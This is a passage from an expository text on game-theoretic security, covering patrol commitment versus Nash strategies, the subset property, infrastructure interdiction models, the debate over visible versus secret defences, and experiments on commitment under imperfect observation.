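The property is enough to make the best commitment a minimax strategy, because the defender can improve on any other commitment. Under any other commitment, the attacker's best payoff is above the minimax level. The targets that give the attacker this payoff are the tempting ones. The defender can start from a minimax strategy and reduce the cover at the tempting targets until each gives the attacker very slightly more than the minimax level. The attacker will still choose among the tempting targets, because all the others give the attacker no more than the minimax level. But each tempting target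 now has more cover than it had under the original commitment, so the defender does better whichever one the attacker strikes.

Only the trimming step requires the subset property, because the defender must be able to remove cover from one target without changing the cover at any other.

A defender in such a game can use the best commitment without knowing whether the attacker has observed it. The commitment gives the defender the highest possible payoff if the attacker has observed it. Otherwise, it is still a best response to any equilibrium strategy the attacker plays, but it may not be the best response to an attacker who strikes at random or from habit.

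### Calculating the patrol

When patrols are interchangeable and each can guard any one target, the defender can find the best commitment without solving a linear program for every target. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues do this with ORIGAMI, which lowers the attacker's highest payoffs while keeping the most attractive targets equally attractive.

Suppose one patrol guards four terminals. Uncovered, they pay the attacker 20, 15, 12 and 6, and a covered terminal pays 0. The procedure starts with no cover anywhere and lowers the attacker's best payoff in stages:

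| Attacker's best payoff | Terminal A (20) | Terminal B (15) | Terminal C (12) | Terminal D (6) | Patrols needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.8 |
| **10** | **0.5** | **0.33** | **0.17** | **0** | **1** |

To bring the payoff at terminal *t* down to a level *x*, the defender needs coverage of

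(U<sub>a</sub><sup>u</sup>(t) − x) / (U<sub>a</sub><sup>u</sup>(t) − U<sub>a</sub><sup>c</sup>(t)).

When the defender has used 0.6 of the patrol, the attacker's best payoff is 12 and terminals A, B and C are equally attractive. Lowering that payoff to 6, where D would become just as attractive, would take 1.8 patrols, and the defender has only one. Each further point of reduction takes 1/20 of a patrol at A, 1/15 at B and 1/12 at C, so the defender splits the remaining 0.4 among them in the ratio 3 to 4 to 5 to keep them equally attractive. C gets the largest share because cover there hurts the attacker least. The attacker's best payoff falls to 10, and D gets no cover because attacking it yields only 6.

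The procedure can also stop because a target has reached full coverage. If, for example, that target is still worth 3 to the attacker when guarded, covering other targets more heavily can't reduce the attacker's best payoff below 3. The defender then covers the other targets just enough to lower the attacker's payoff from each to 3 where possible, and may have patrol time left over.

In the two-target game, putting half the patrol at target 1 lowers the attacker's expected payoff there from 4 to 2. The defender then splits the other half, adding 1/6 of the patrol to target 1 and putting 1/3 at target 2, which gives the familiar split of 2/3 and 1/3.

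The defender's own losses affect the patrol only after this calculation, when the defender chooses which of the equally attractive targets to guard very slightly less. In this class of game, estimates of how attractive each target is to an attacker therefore affect the patrol far more than estimates of how much the defender would lose if it were attacked.

Korzhyk and colleagues also show that there is only one such patrol plan if no target, when fully guarded, gives the attacker exactly the minimax payoff. The coverage formula then gives the least cover that each tempting target needs. These amounts must use up all the patrols, because otherwise the defender could add a little cover everywhere and lower the attacker's payoff further. The attacker's equilibrium probabilities are also unique if no unguarded target gives exactly the minimax payoff. In that case, the probability of an attack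 on each target the attacker might choose is inversely proportional to b<sub>t</sub>, the defender's benefit from cover there.

### When a patrol cannot skip a target

The boat in the three-pier harbour violates the subset property, because both of its routes pass pier 2. Korzhyk and colleagues use an example with four targets to show how much the two solutions can differ when this property fails. In it, one patrol takes either route A, which covers targets 1 and 2, or route B, which covers targets 3 and 4.

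| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender: covered / uncovered | 10 / 9 | −2 / −3 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Attacker: covered / uncovered | 2 / 5 | 3 / 4 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |

The payoffs are artificial, because the defender would welcome an attack on target 1, as if it were a decoy, and the attacker never wants to attack targets 3 and 4. If the patrol takes route A with probability *p*, the attacker averages 5 − 3*p* at target 1 and 4 − *p* at target 2, so target 1 is the better choice until *p* reaches one half.

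A defender who commits therefore takes route A half the time and gets 9.5 from an attack on target 1. The rest of the time, the patrol guards two targets that nobody wants to attack, just to stay away from target 1. In simultaneous play, staying away doesn't help because the attacker can't see it. So the defender always takes route A, the attacker strikes target 2, and the defender gets −2.

The choice of patrol now depends on whether the attacker is watching:

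| Defender's patrol | Attacker sees the odds | Attacker expects route A every day |
|---|---|---|
| Route A half the time | 9.5 | −2.5 |
| Route A every day | −2 | −2 |

A defender loses 0.5 points by wrongly assuming that the attacker observes the patrols, and 11.5 points by wrongly assuming that the attacker doesn't. Other payoffs could change how these losses compare.

If the patrol may leave out part of a route, the two solutions agree again. The defender can cover targets 1 and 2 together two thirds of the time and target 2 alone the rest of the time. The attacker then gets 3 from either target, and an attack on target 1 gives the defender 9⅔, which is better than 9.5. This patrol is also a Nash strategy.

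The same payoffs show that the equivalence runs in only one direction, because a Nash strategy need not be the best commitment. With two patrols that can each guard any one target, the defender can guard target 2 all the time and target 1 two thirds of the time. Attacking either target then gives the attacker 3, and a third of a patrol is left over. If the defender uses it on target 3 or target 4, the attacker can be steered to target 1 and the defender gets 9⅔. Using it on target 1 is also a Nash strategy, but an attacker who sees it prefers target 2, and the defender gets −2. In simultaneous play, the defender gets −2 with either strategy. A defender who is unsure whether anyone is watching should therefore calculate the best commitment, since an arbitrary Nash strategy may do very badly if the attacker observes it.

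Patrols at Los Angeles airport satisfy the subset property because each team guards a single place. Korzhyk and colleagues say port patrols satisfy it too, which holds only if a boat can pass a pier without protecting it. Air marshals don't satisfy it, because they have to fly complete tours. A marshal could in principle travel as an ordinary passenger on one leg, but that leg would count as uncovered only if the marshal were committed to not intervening in a hijacking and the hijackers believed this.

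### Several attacks at once

The equivalence can also fail when the attacker strikes several targets on the same day, even if every patrol is free to guard any single target. In another example from Korzhyk and colleagues, the defender has one patrol and three targets:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender: covered / uncovered | −10 / −11 | 0 / −3 | 0 / −3 |
| Attacker: covered / uncovered | 1 / 3 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 |

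Any attack on target 1 does the defender severe harm, and a patrol there barely reduces it. The main reason to guard target 1 is to persuade the attacker to choose another target.

| | Coverage of targets 1, 2 and 3 | Attacker strikes | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attack, with commitment | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | target 2 or 3 | −2.5 |
| One attack, simultaneous play | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | target 1 with probability 0.6, the others with 0.2 each | −7.2 |
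| Two attacks, with commitment | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | targets 2 and 3 | −5 |
| Two attacks, simultaneous play | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | target 1, and either target 2 or 3 | −12.5 |

With one attack, the patrol is the same with or without commitment, although it can't deter the attacker in simultaneous play. Cover has only a small benefit at target 1, but the defender is still willing to guard it because the attacker strikes it three times as often as either of the other targets.

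With two attacks, the attacker would have to double those probabilities to keep the defender willing to patrol all three targets, but target 1's would then rise from 0.6 to an impossible 1.2. The defender therefore does better by moving the patrol to targets 2 and 3, where cover saves 3 points instead of 1. The attacker is then certain to strike target 1.

Korzhyk and colleagues give a sufficient condition for this. The best commitment remains a Nash strategy with several attacks if it is also the best commitment against a single attack, and if each target's probability of being attacked in the single-attack case, multiplied by the number of attacks, is at most 1. Three identical targets meet the condition with two attacks, since each target's probability rises from one third to two thirds.

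In the three-target example, adding a second attack changes the patrol in simultaneous play but not the best commitment. The reverse happens in another of their games. There, the attacker is certain to hit target 1, and in simultaneous play the defender guards it all the time, whether there is one attack or two. Against two attacks, a defender who commits moves half the patrol to target 2, where an attack would lose the defender 9 or 10 points. The attacker's second strike then goes to target 3, where the defender loses only 1. The defender gets −2 with commitment and −10 without it.

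### How often the patrols differ

To see how common such cases are, Korzhyk and colleagues generated random games with ten targets, 1,000 for each combination of settings. They varied the number of patrols, the number of attacks, and the number and size of the sets of targets that one patrol could cover. The payoffs were whole numbers between −10 and 10, and cover always helped the defender and hurt the attacker. For each game they computed a best commitment and then used a linear program to check whether any attacker strategy would make it part of a Nash equilibrium.

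With one attack and patrols that guard single targets, the best commitment was always a Nash strategy, as expected from the theorem. When each patrol had to cover every target in a fixed set of two or three, the best commitment was not a Nash strategy in generally fewer than 6% of games, and these mismatches disappeared as the number of available sets grew. The researchers find this encouraging for air marshals, who mostly fly pairs of flights and have many pairs to choose from. With two or three attacks, mismatches were much more common across a wide range of settings.

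These figures show how often the two patrols differ, but not how much the defender loses when they do. Commitment can still be valuable when they rarely differ, since the defender in the two-target game gains a full point without changing the patrol. *On the value of commitment* (Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer, 2014) studies the size of the gain for several types of game, with separate measures for pure and mixed commitments.

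Random payoffs may also be a poor guide to real targets. In *GUARD*, a collection of test games built from public data, Krever, Černý and colleagues (2025) prove that random payoffs make the defender's task unrealistically easy. In their model, an attack on a guarded target gives both sides 0. If the target is unguarded, the attacker gains a random amount between 0 and 1, and the defender loses another, unrelated random amount in the same range. As the number of targets *T* grows, a defender with one patrol and the power to commit can expect to lose only about 1/√*T*, up to a constant factor.

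When there are many targets, the attacker's preferences hardly constrain the defender. In a rough calculation with 100 targets, the 14 or so most attractive all pay the attacker between 0.86 and 1, so one patrol is enough to make them equally attractive. The defender's losses at those 14 are unrelated to the attacker's gains, so the defender probably loses less than 0.1 at one or more of them and can steer the attacker there.

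The theorem doesn't apply directly to the 2011 simulations, which had only ten targets and drew the payoffs differently. But those simulations also drew the two sides' payoffs independently, and that independence makes it easy to find targets whose loss would hurt the defender little. Krever and colleagues saw similar distortions in games on realistic maps when only the targets' values were random, so a realistic layout doesn't prevent them.

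Their own games take target values from data, including elephant movements in a Cameroonian national park and the population around power stations, hospitals and schools in New York. If an attacker and a defender both care about how many people live near a target, the targets that most attract the attacker are also the ones the defender most wants to protect. The game is then closer to zero-sum, and there are fewer targets to steer the attacker towards whose loss would do the defender little harm. The defender is therefore likely to gain less from commitment than in a random game.

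## When should an allocation be fixed and visible, and when random?

A defender can commit to a fixed deployment, such as a wall, a permanent checkpoint or a sensor on a mast, or to the odds of a lottery over deployments. An attacker can study either one beforehand, but a fixed deployment also gives away which places have no protection. In the two-target game, where an unguarded hit costs the defender 3 at target 1 and 6 at target 2 and the attacker gains more from target 1, the difference is large:

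| Patrol | What the attacker knows | Attacker strikes | Defender's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at target 1 | the post | target 2 | −6 |
| Always at target 2 | the post | target 1 | −3 |
| Target 1 two thirds of the time, otherwise target 2 | the odds | target 1 | −1 |
| Target 1 two thirds of the time, otherwise target 2 | each day's post | the unguarded target | −5 |

The last figure is 2/3 × (−6) + 1/3 × (−3). If the attacker sees each day's draw, the defender does best by keeping the patrol at target 2 permanently.

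Most attackers will fall between these extremes. Suppose a lookout discovers the day's post on a fraction *q* of days, and the attacker relies on the odds on the other days. The random patrol then averages −1 − 4*q*, which beats −3 as long as *q* is below one half. Intermediate odds gain the defender nothing. If the patrol spends a fraction *c* of its days at target 1, up to two thirds, the average is −3 + 3*c*(1 − 2*q*), so the best *c* is two thirds when the lookout finds the post less than half the time and zero when the lookout finds it more often.

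### Splitting a defence instead of drawing lots

A defender who can divide a resource may not need to randomize. Suppose twelve guards replace the single patrol, with eight at target 1 and four at target 2, and each guard lowers the chance of a successful attack there by one twelfth. An attack on target 1 then succeeds a third of the time, as it does against the random patrol, and the defender again averages −1. A lookout doesn't help the attacker, because the guards stand in the same places every day.

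Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, proves that when a defender spreads resources over several sites before an attacker chooses one, the defender has a single equilibrium allocation, which involves no randomizing. It is the same minimax solution as in the patrol games, with shares of a budget in place of probabilities.

Whether a split does as well as a lottery depends on how protection grows with the number of guards. In the table below, *s* is the share of the guards at a target. In every row, the full team makes a target safe, and an attack on an unguarded target always succeeds.

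| How guards add up | Chance that an attack succeeds | Best share at target 1 | Defender's average with a fixed split |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first guards matter most | (1 − *s*)² | 59% | −0.51 |
| Every guard matters equally | 1 − *s* | 67% | −1 |
| The last guards matter most | 1 − *s*² | 73% | −1.39 |
| Only the full team is any use | 1 unless *s* = 1 | 0% | −3 |

Moving the whole team at random gives −1 in every row, so it is better than the fixed split when a half-strength defence achieves little, and worse when returns diminish. The case of air marshals is close to the one in the bottom row. Bier (2005) remarks in *Choosing What to Protect* that if marshals could be divided, it might well be best to put a fraction of one on every flight. Because they can't be, and there are too few for every flight, an airline's passengers are safer if hijackers cannot tell which flights have one.

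### Hardening a system against the worst attack

Planners who protect pipelines or power grids usually choose fixed defences. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, describe two families of models for this purpose. In a defender–attacker model, the defender picks which assets to protect within a budget, and the attacker sees the choice and does as much damage as possible. If *x* is the defence plan and *y* the attack plan, the defender solves

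min<sub>x</sub> max<sub>y</sub> damage(*x*, *y*).

One of Brown and colleagues' examples is a subway system with fewer guard teams than stations. Both sides put the same value on each station, and a guarded station is safe. With, say, three stations worth 12, 6 and 4, one team and one attack, the best fixed plan guards the most valuable station and loses 6. If the team instead guards the first station two thirds of the time and the second one third, the attacker's expected gain is 4 at every station, so the defender's expected loss falls to 4. Because the game is zero-sum, commitment gains nothing over simultaneous play, and the two-point improvement comes entirely from randomizing. Brown and colleagues' formulation cannot find this solution because it treats every station as either guarded or not. That restriction suits concrete barriers better than mobile teams.

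A defender–attacker–defender model adds a third move, in which the operator runs whatever is left of the system as cheaply as possible:

min<sub>w</sub> max<sub>x</sub> min<sub>y</sub> cost(*w*, *x*, *y*),

where *w* is now the set of assets to harden, *x* the attack and *y* the operating plan. The third move matters in a power grid because the harm from losing one line depends on which others can carry its load.

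Brown and colleagues solved such a model for a standard test grid with 69 power lines. The attacker could cut lines at four places, and the defender could make eight lines invulnerable.

| Lines the defender hardens | Cost of the worst remaining attack, per hour |
|---|---|
| None | $915,023 |
| The four lines in the worst attack, plus the best four others | $538,192 |
| The best eight lines | $421,028 |

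The best plan hardens only two of the four lines that an attacker would cut in the undefended grid. The attacker then leaves the other two alone, because cutting them does the most harm when the hardened lines are cut too. The natural rule of covering the worst attack first costs 28% more. For the same reason, Brown and colleagues object to ranked lists of assets, in which a planner with more money moves further down the list. For example, a town with one bomb-disposal truck should station it in the centre, but if the town gets a second, it may be better to station both elsewhere.

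These models assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the system and its defences. Brown and colleagues defend this assumption as prudent because an attacker who knows less can do no more harm. That is true when the attacker's only aim is to maximize the defender's loss, but in the two-target game, an attacker with other aims does the defender more harm when guessing the patrol odds than when knowing them.

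### Blocking routes

Interdiction models apply the same reasoning to movement through a network of junctions and the links between them, called arcs. In *Shortest-Path Network Interdiction* (Israeli and Wood, 2002), a planner with a limited budget removes or lengthens arcs to make the shortest remaining route as long as possible. In another version, the planner removes a fixed number of arcs to minimize how much an opponent can ship through the rest of the network. Kevin Wood, whose 1993 paper on deterministic interdiction helped establish the field, proved that this second problem is computationally hard on general networks. In both versions, the opponent sees the planner's changes and then takes the best way through.

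Washburn and Wood (1995), in *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction*, instead let the planner choose an inspection point at random and the smuggler choose a route at random. They had drug shipments through Latin America and the Caribbean in mind. To compare the two approaches, suppose a paved road and a dirt track run from the border to a village, and a single bridge leads from the village to the city. The police have one checkpoint, which catches a passing smuggler with probability 0.6 on the road, 0.3 on the track and 0.1 on the busy bridge.

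| Checkpoint | Chance of detection if the smuggler sees where it is | Chance of detection if the smuggler knows only the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the road, or always on the track | 0 | 0 |
| Always on the bridge | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Road one third of the time, track two thirds | 0 | 0.2 |

The random checkpoint catches the smuggler with probability 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.2 on the road and 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.2 on the track. The police can't do better, because a smuggler who takes the road 1/3 of the time and the track 2/3 of the time faces a risk of at most 0.2 wherever the checkpoint is.

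If a scanner raises the detection rate on the bridge to 0.25, a permanent checkpoint there becomes the best choice. It works just as well if the smuggler knows about it, because every route crosses the bridge. To compare sites in general, we can look at each set of arcs that together block every route and add up 1 divided by the detection probability for each arc. The set with the smallest total is the best place to inspect, and the chance of detection is 1 divided by that total. The road and track give 1/0.6 + 1/0.3 = 5, so the chance of detection is 0.2, while the bridge gives 10 without the scanner and 4 with it. Finding the set with the smallest total is a minimum-cut problem, which computers solve quickly even when a network has too many routes to list.

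Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Orlin (2013), in *On the power of randomization in network interdiction*, measure how much a planner can achieve by randomizing which arcs to close against an opponent who ships in bulk. One of their networks has many small roads leading to a junction and a few large ones leading out of it. Suppose ten small roads carry one truckload each, two bridges of unlimited capacity lead onward, and the planner can close one road or bridge. If the shipper sees the closure before choosing routes, the planner should close a small road, and nine loads get through. Closing a bridge would achieve nothing, because all ten loads would use the other one. But if the shipper has to choose routes knowing only that the planner will close one of the two bridges with equal probability, five loads get through on average.

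With a hundred small roads, 99 loads get through a fixed closure and 50, on average, get through a random one. Bertsimas and colleagues prove that with *n* closures, randomizing cuts the flow by at most a factor of *n* + 1, and that networks like this one come arbitrarily close to that limit. They also show that the random planner does as well as one who sees the shipper's plan before deciding what to close. But if the shipper learns the result of the coin toss in time, all ten loads in the ten-load example get through, one more than with the fixed closure.

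Brown and colleagues' defender–attacker model of the border near Yuma, Arizona, is closer to a real deployment, though its results are calculated, not measured in the field. With no new defences, an infiltrator who takes the best route has a 0.04 chance of being detected. A visible package of one checkpoint, an observation post, two road patrols, sensors and a helicopter raises this to 0.07, and a second checkpoint raises it to 0.11. A hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks on the route through downtown Yuma raise it to 0.6.

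The last figure, 0.6, is not a fair measure of what randomizing can do, because the equipment is different and the infiltrator is unaware that the roadblocks exist, not merely uncertain about them. Brown and colleagues expect infiltrators to learn about the roadblocks, and suggest that a zero-sum game may then be the better model. In such a game, as in Washburn and Wood's, the infiltrator knows that roadblocks may appear and spreads the risk over several routes, so a defender should not expect to keep achieving 0.6.

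### The case for visible defences

Economists who study counterterrorism spending have argued for letting attackers see it. In *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) consider a defender who does not know which location the attacker values most. In Bier's earlier summary of the model, spending at a location lowers the chance that an attack there succeeds, with diminishing returns. The attacker sees the spending and strikes where the value of success times its probability is highest.

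Bier and her co-authors find that a defender may not want to make a location safer even if doing so costs nothing. Suppose the defender would lose 100 from a successful attack on a railway station and 20 from a successful attack on an office, and that attacks on the station succeed half the time. All potential attackers value the station at 10. Half of them also value the office at 10, and the other half value it at 20.

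| Chance that an attack on the office succeeds | First kind of attacker strikes | Second kind strikes | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | station | station | 50 |
| 0.4 | station | office | 29 |
| 0.6 | office | office | 12 |
| 1 | office | office | 20 |

Better locks on the office protect it mainly by diverting attackers to the station, so the defender would rather leave the office fairly easy to attack, provided attackers can see that it is.

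The defender may also leave some locations unprotected, especially if the budget is small and the locations differ greatly in value. Bier applies this to American security grants, which guaranteed every state 0.75% of the total whatever its risk. She argues that such grants waste money on unlikely targets and may deflect attacks towards more damaging ones. Having many similar targets can also make it reasonable to leave them unprotected. If an attacker is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 similar buildings and a successful attack costs $10 million, protecting one building saves at most $10,000 on average, and less if attacks move elsewhere.

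Deflection is useful only to a defender who bears the losses at both places. Separate owners each have a reason to push attackers towards their neighbours, and Bier shows that they can end up in a security race, spending more in total than a single defender would. She imagines a technology that makes buildings invulnerable but is worth installing only in those of more than 100 storeys. If attackers switch to buildings of 99 storeys, almost nobody benefits except the owners of the tallest ones. Visible defences benefit the public more clearly if the attacker gives up altogether, which can happen in her model when attacks are costly.

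Bier argues for publicity on the usual grounds for commitment, that a defender can always announce the allocation it would have chosen in secret, or a better one. This argument holds when the defender can divide its budget finely, because the best secret allocation is then a fixed plan. With a single patrol, the best secret plan is random. In the two-target game, announcing the odds raises the defender's average payoff from −2 to −1, but announcing each day's post lowers it to −3 at best. An agency can therefore gain by publishing how often it patrols each place while keeping the roster secret.

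A defender who has allocated resources badly is another exception. A patrol that never leaves target 1 loses 6 if the attacker knows this, but only 2 on average if the attacker keeps to the equilibrium odds. Bier accepts that such a defender might well prefer secrecy, although correcting the allocation and publishing the new odds would be better.

### The case for secrecy

Even a defender with a good plan can have other reasons for secrecy. Bier points out that attackers can learn what is valuable from what the defender protects. A company that puts its strongest security around one server shows thieves where to look, so it may do better to hide the security or set up decoys. Some attackers also prefer well-defended targets. Some hackers enjoy the challenge, and terrorists may gain more publicity from hitting the Pentagon than from hitting an unprotected site. For these attackers, announcing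 a defence makes the target more attractive, which the standard model rules out.

Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, studies a similar dilemma. Extra spending at a weak site reduces the damage from an attack there, but it may also reveal the weakness and attract the attack. Powell finds an equilibrium in which the defender spends the same amounts regardless of which sites are weak, so the attacker learns nothing from the spending. But if extra money helps most at the weak sites, protecting them can matter more than keeping their weakness secret.

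In *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*, Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) study a defender that can tell the truth about its defences, say nothing or lie. Earlier work by Zhuang and Bier suggested that a defender with no private information should tell the truth, as long as doing so costs no more than concealment. But when the defender knows something about itself that the attacker cannot observe, such as how well its equipment works, secrecy or deception is strictly better in some of the 2010 paper's numerical examples, because it makes an attractive target look unattractive.

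Keeping quiet about defenses can deter attacks when enough defenders are strong. Suppose an attacker gains 10 from a successful attack and gives up 4 to make any attempt. Attacks succeed against strong defenders 20% of the time and against weak ones 80% of the time, so an informed attacker expects a net loss of 2 against a strong defender and a net gain of 4 against a weak one. If three quarters of defenders are strong and all defenders keep quiet, an attack succeeds 35% of the time on average. The expected gain is 3.5, less than the 4 given up, so nobody attacks. If only half are strong, the expected gain is 5 and silence no longer deters attacks. Strong defenders should then prove their strength if they can, and attackers will infer that those who stay silent are weak.

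How long a deception lasts depends on what the attacker finds out afterwards. In Zhuang and colleagues' model, a defender can benefit from deception for only one period if the attacker learns the true defences at the start of the next, because the attacker can then compare them with the earlier claim and work out what kind of defender it faces. The benefit can last longer if the defences stay hidden, which is easier with a buried sensor that may go unnoticed for years than with a uniformed patrol that attackers can see every time it goes out.

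## What if the attacker sees little, or nothing?

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even the slightest chance of the follower misreading the leader's choice can eliminate the advantage of moving first.

Bagwell's example is the two-by-two game of Up and Down, with constants added to the payoffs. Up always gives the leader one point more than Down, but the follower answers Up with Left and Down with Right. If the follower sees the leader play Down, the leader therefore gets 2, compared with 1 in simultaneous play. Now suppose the follower instead receives a report of the leader's choice, and 1% of reports are wrong.

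In an equilibrium, each player has correct expectations about the other's strategy. A follower who is certain that the leader will play Down treats a report of Up as an error and plays Right whatever the report. The leader can then switch to Up and collect 3, so no equilibrium has the leader playing Down for certain. There is an equilibrium in which the leader plays Up for certain, because the follower then plays Left after either report and the leader would lose by switching to Down. In that equilibrium, the leader's payoff is again 1. The argument holds however small the error rate is, even at one wrong report in a million.

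### Recovering the advantage by mixing

In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997), Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on considering only pure strategies. Suppose the leader plays Down 99% of the time. A report of Up is then equally likely to be true (1% × 99%) or false (99% × 1%), so the follower is indifferent after seeing one and can mix. If the follower plays Right after 49% of the Up reports and after every Down report, the leader averages 1.99 from either row and has no reason to change the mix.

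When the error rate is *ε*, the leader plays Down with probability 1 − *ε*, and the follower plays Right after a report of Up with probability (1 − 4*ε*)/(2 − 4*ε*).

| Accuracy of the report | Leader plays Down | Follower plays Right after a report of Up | Leader's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 49% | 1.99 |
| 90% | 90% | 37.5% | 1.875 |
| 75% | 75% | 0% | 1.5 |

Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed every equilibrium of Bagwell's example and found that this equilibrium exists only when accuracy is at least 75%. In a third equilibrium, the leader rarely plays Down and gets barely more than 1. Van Damme and Hurkens use a theory of equilibrium selection to argue for the equilibrium that favours the leader, but a reader who rejects that theory still has three candidates.

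Bagwell's argument is about a leader who commits to a single action, but it can be extended to a defender who commits to odds. In the two-target game, the defender's best commitment is to patrol target 1 two thirds of the time. An attacker who sees this strikes target 1, and the defender gets −1. Now suppose the attacker is already certain of those odds and attributes any discrepancy in their own counts of patrols to chance. If this attacker always struck target 1, the defender would secretly keep the patrol there every day. The only stable outcome with fixed odds is then that of simultaneous play, in which the attacker strikes each target some of the time and the defender gets −2.

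*How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) argues that commitment loses its value only if the follower has no use for information about what the leader did. A follower with any doubt about the leader's preferences or rationality has a use for it. The paper acknowledges that this is a new perspective on known results about commitment rather than a new theorem. It suits policing, though, because an attacker is unlikely to know the patrol odds before watching any patrols.

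Their main example also shows that the kind of imperfection matters. A firm earns 6 in simultaneous play and 7 if it commits to a large output and its rival adapts. The rival sees the firm's output perfectly with probability *p* and otherwise sees nothing, and the firm doesn't know which. If the firm secretly goes back to the smaller output, it earns 6 if the rival sees this and 10 if not, an average of 10 − 4*p*. The firm therefore gains nothing by switching once *p* reaches three quarters. Pure commitment survives when the rival sees nothing a quarter of the time, but not when the rival always sees a report with a 1% error rate, because the rival can then dismiss a surprising report as an error.

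### When looking has a price

An attacker may be able to see everything, but only by spending time or risking arrest. In a 2004 paper, Felix Várdy studied followers who can see the leader's action at a small cost. If the leader plays a pure strategy, the follower already knows what looking would reveal and so never looks, and the leader's advantage disappears, as it does with noise.

Mixing again restores the value of commitment. Suppose that looking at the leader's row reduces the follower's payoff by 0.05 in the Up and Down game. If the leader plays Down 95% of the time, a follower who doesn't look plays Right and averages 0.95. A follower who looks always answers correctly and also gets 0.95 after the deduction, so the follower is willing to look half the time. The leader then gets 2 from Down and an average of 2 from Up, which yields 1 when the follower looks and 3 when the follower doesn't.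 The leader therefore keeps the full value of the pure commitment, as long as it plays Up just often enough to make looking worthwhile.

*The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) analyses contests in which rivals spend effort to win a prize, such as two lobbies seeking a law. The leader has a single best level of effort whatever it believes about the follower, so it never randomises. The follower can predict that effort and never pays to look, so any observation cost removes the leader's advantage from commitment. In a tournament, the follower sees the result of the leader's effort, which also depends on luck and so can't be predicted exactly. For example, a long jumper can't work out a rival's distance by reasoning about the rival's training. Looking is therefore worth a small cost, and the leader keeps the whole advantage.

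The same distinction applies to patrols. An attacker who has worked out the odds in the two-target game gains nothing by checking them. But the day's draw is still uncertain, and an attacker who sees it averages 8/3 instead of 4/3. A lookout is therefore worth up to 4/3 to the attacker, and the defender needs to keep the draw secret.

Two later papers identify conditions under which commitment has value. In *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013), Morgan and Várdy extend their negative result to several standard models of competition between firms, but find that the value of commitment returns if players sometimes err. They use quantal response, a model in which people choose better options more often but not always. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, lets the second player in a contest choose how precise a signal to buy. The game then has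 a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment, and in that equilibrium the leader earns more than when observation is free and perfect.

### Laboratory tests

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction on students in Berlin. A leader who committed earned 4.80 German marks if the follower went along and 1.60 if not, compared with 3.20 in the equilibrium without commitment. In the sessions with noise, each leader wrote a choice inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips, which determined whether the experimenters wrote the true or the false choice on the outside. The follower saw only the outside before deciding, then opened the envelope to see the true choice. No two players were paired more than once.

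| Wrong signals | Leaders who committed in the first round | Leaders who committed in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None, 5 rounds | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1%, 5 rounds | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10%, 5 rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, 10 rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

With 10% noise in the signal, leaders committed more often as they gained experience, whereas Bagwell's pure equilibrium predicts that they would stop. The noise discouraged many of them at first, but they learned that followers trusted the signal. Followers who received the signal for commitment refused to go along in only 16 of 212 cases, about as rarely as followers who saw the choice directly. Without noise, commitment declined slightly, which seems to have come from boredom, as several leaders switched for no visible reason.

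These results can't show whether the students had found van Damme and Hurkens's mixed equilibrium or simply believed what they read. The two explanations differ mainly in what followers do after a signal of no commitment, and such signals became too rare to tell which is right. The second explanation would be better for a defender, because it doesn't require either side to balance its choices precisely.

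In a 2004 laboratory study by Morgan and Várdy, followers could pay to see the leader's choice. Leaders kept most of their advantage from moving first when the price was low, but lost it when the price was high. Followers also looked less often as the price rose. In the mixed equilibrium of the Up and Down game, by contrast, they look half the time at any price low enough for that equilibrium to exist.

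Success in such small games may not carry over to larger ones. Hildenbrand (2010), in *Cournot or Stackelberg Competition?*, reports that play was close to the Stackelberg prediction in the noisy games with two choices per player, but not in a later experiment with 20. Noise may not be the cause, since leaders in similar market experiments with perfect observation also held back, and followers often refused to give way. In all these studies the leader committed to an action rather than to a set of probabilities, so they test whether people respond to an imperfect signal, not how well attackers judge a patrol's probabilities.

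### An attacker who may or may not be watching

Korzhyk and colleagues suggest a model for a defender who doesn't know whether the attacker can observe the patrol odds. The defender chooses the odds, and the attacker then either learns them exactly, with probability *p*, or learns nothing. The model is the Stackelberg game when *p* is 1 and simultaneous play when *p* is 0.

The subset property guarantees that the best commitment is also a Nash strategy when the attacker makes only one attack. Whenever the best commitment is a Nash strategy, no other patrol does better, whether the attacker sees the patrol odds or plays the Nash mix without seeing them. The same patrol is therefore an equilibrium choice for every *p*.

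In the two-target game, the defender gets −1 from an attacker who sees the odds and −2 from one who doesn't, so the average is

*p* × (−1) + (1 − *p*) × (−2) = −2 + *p*.

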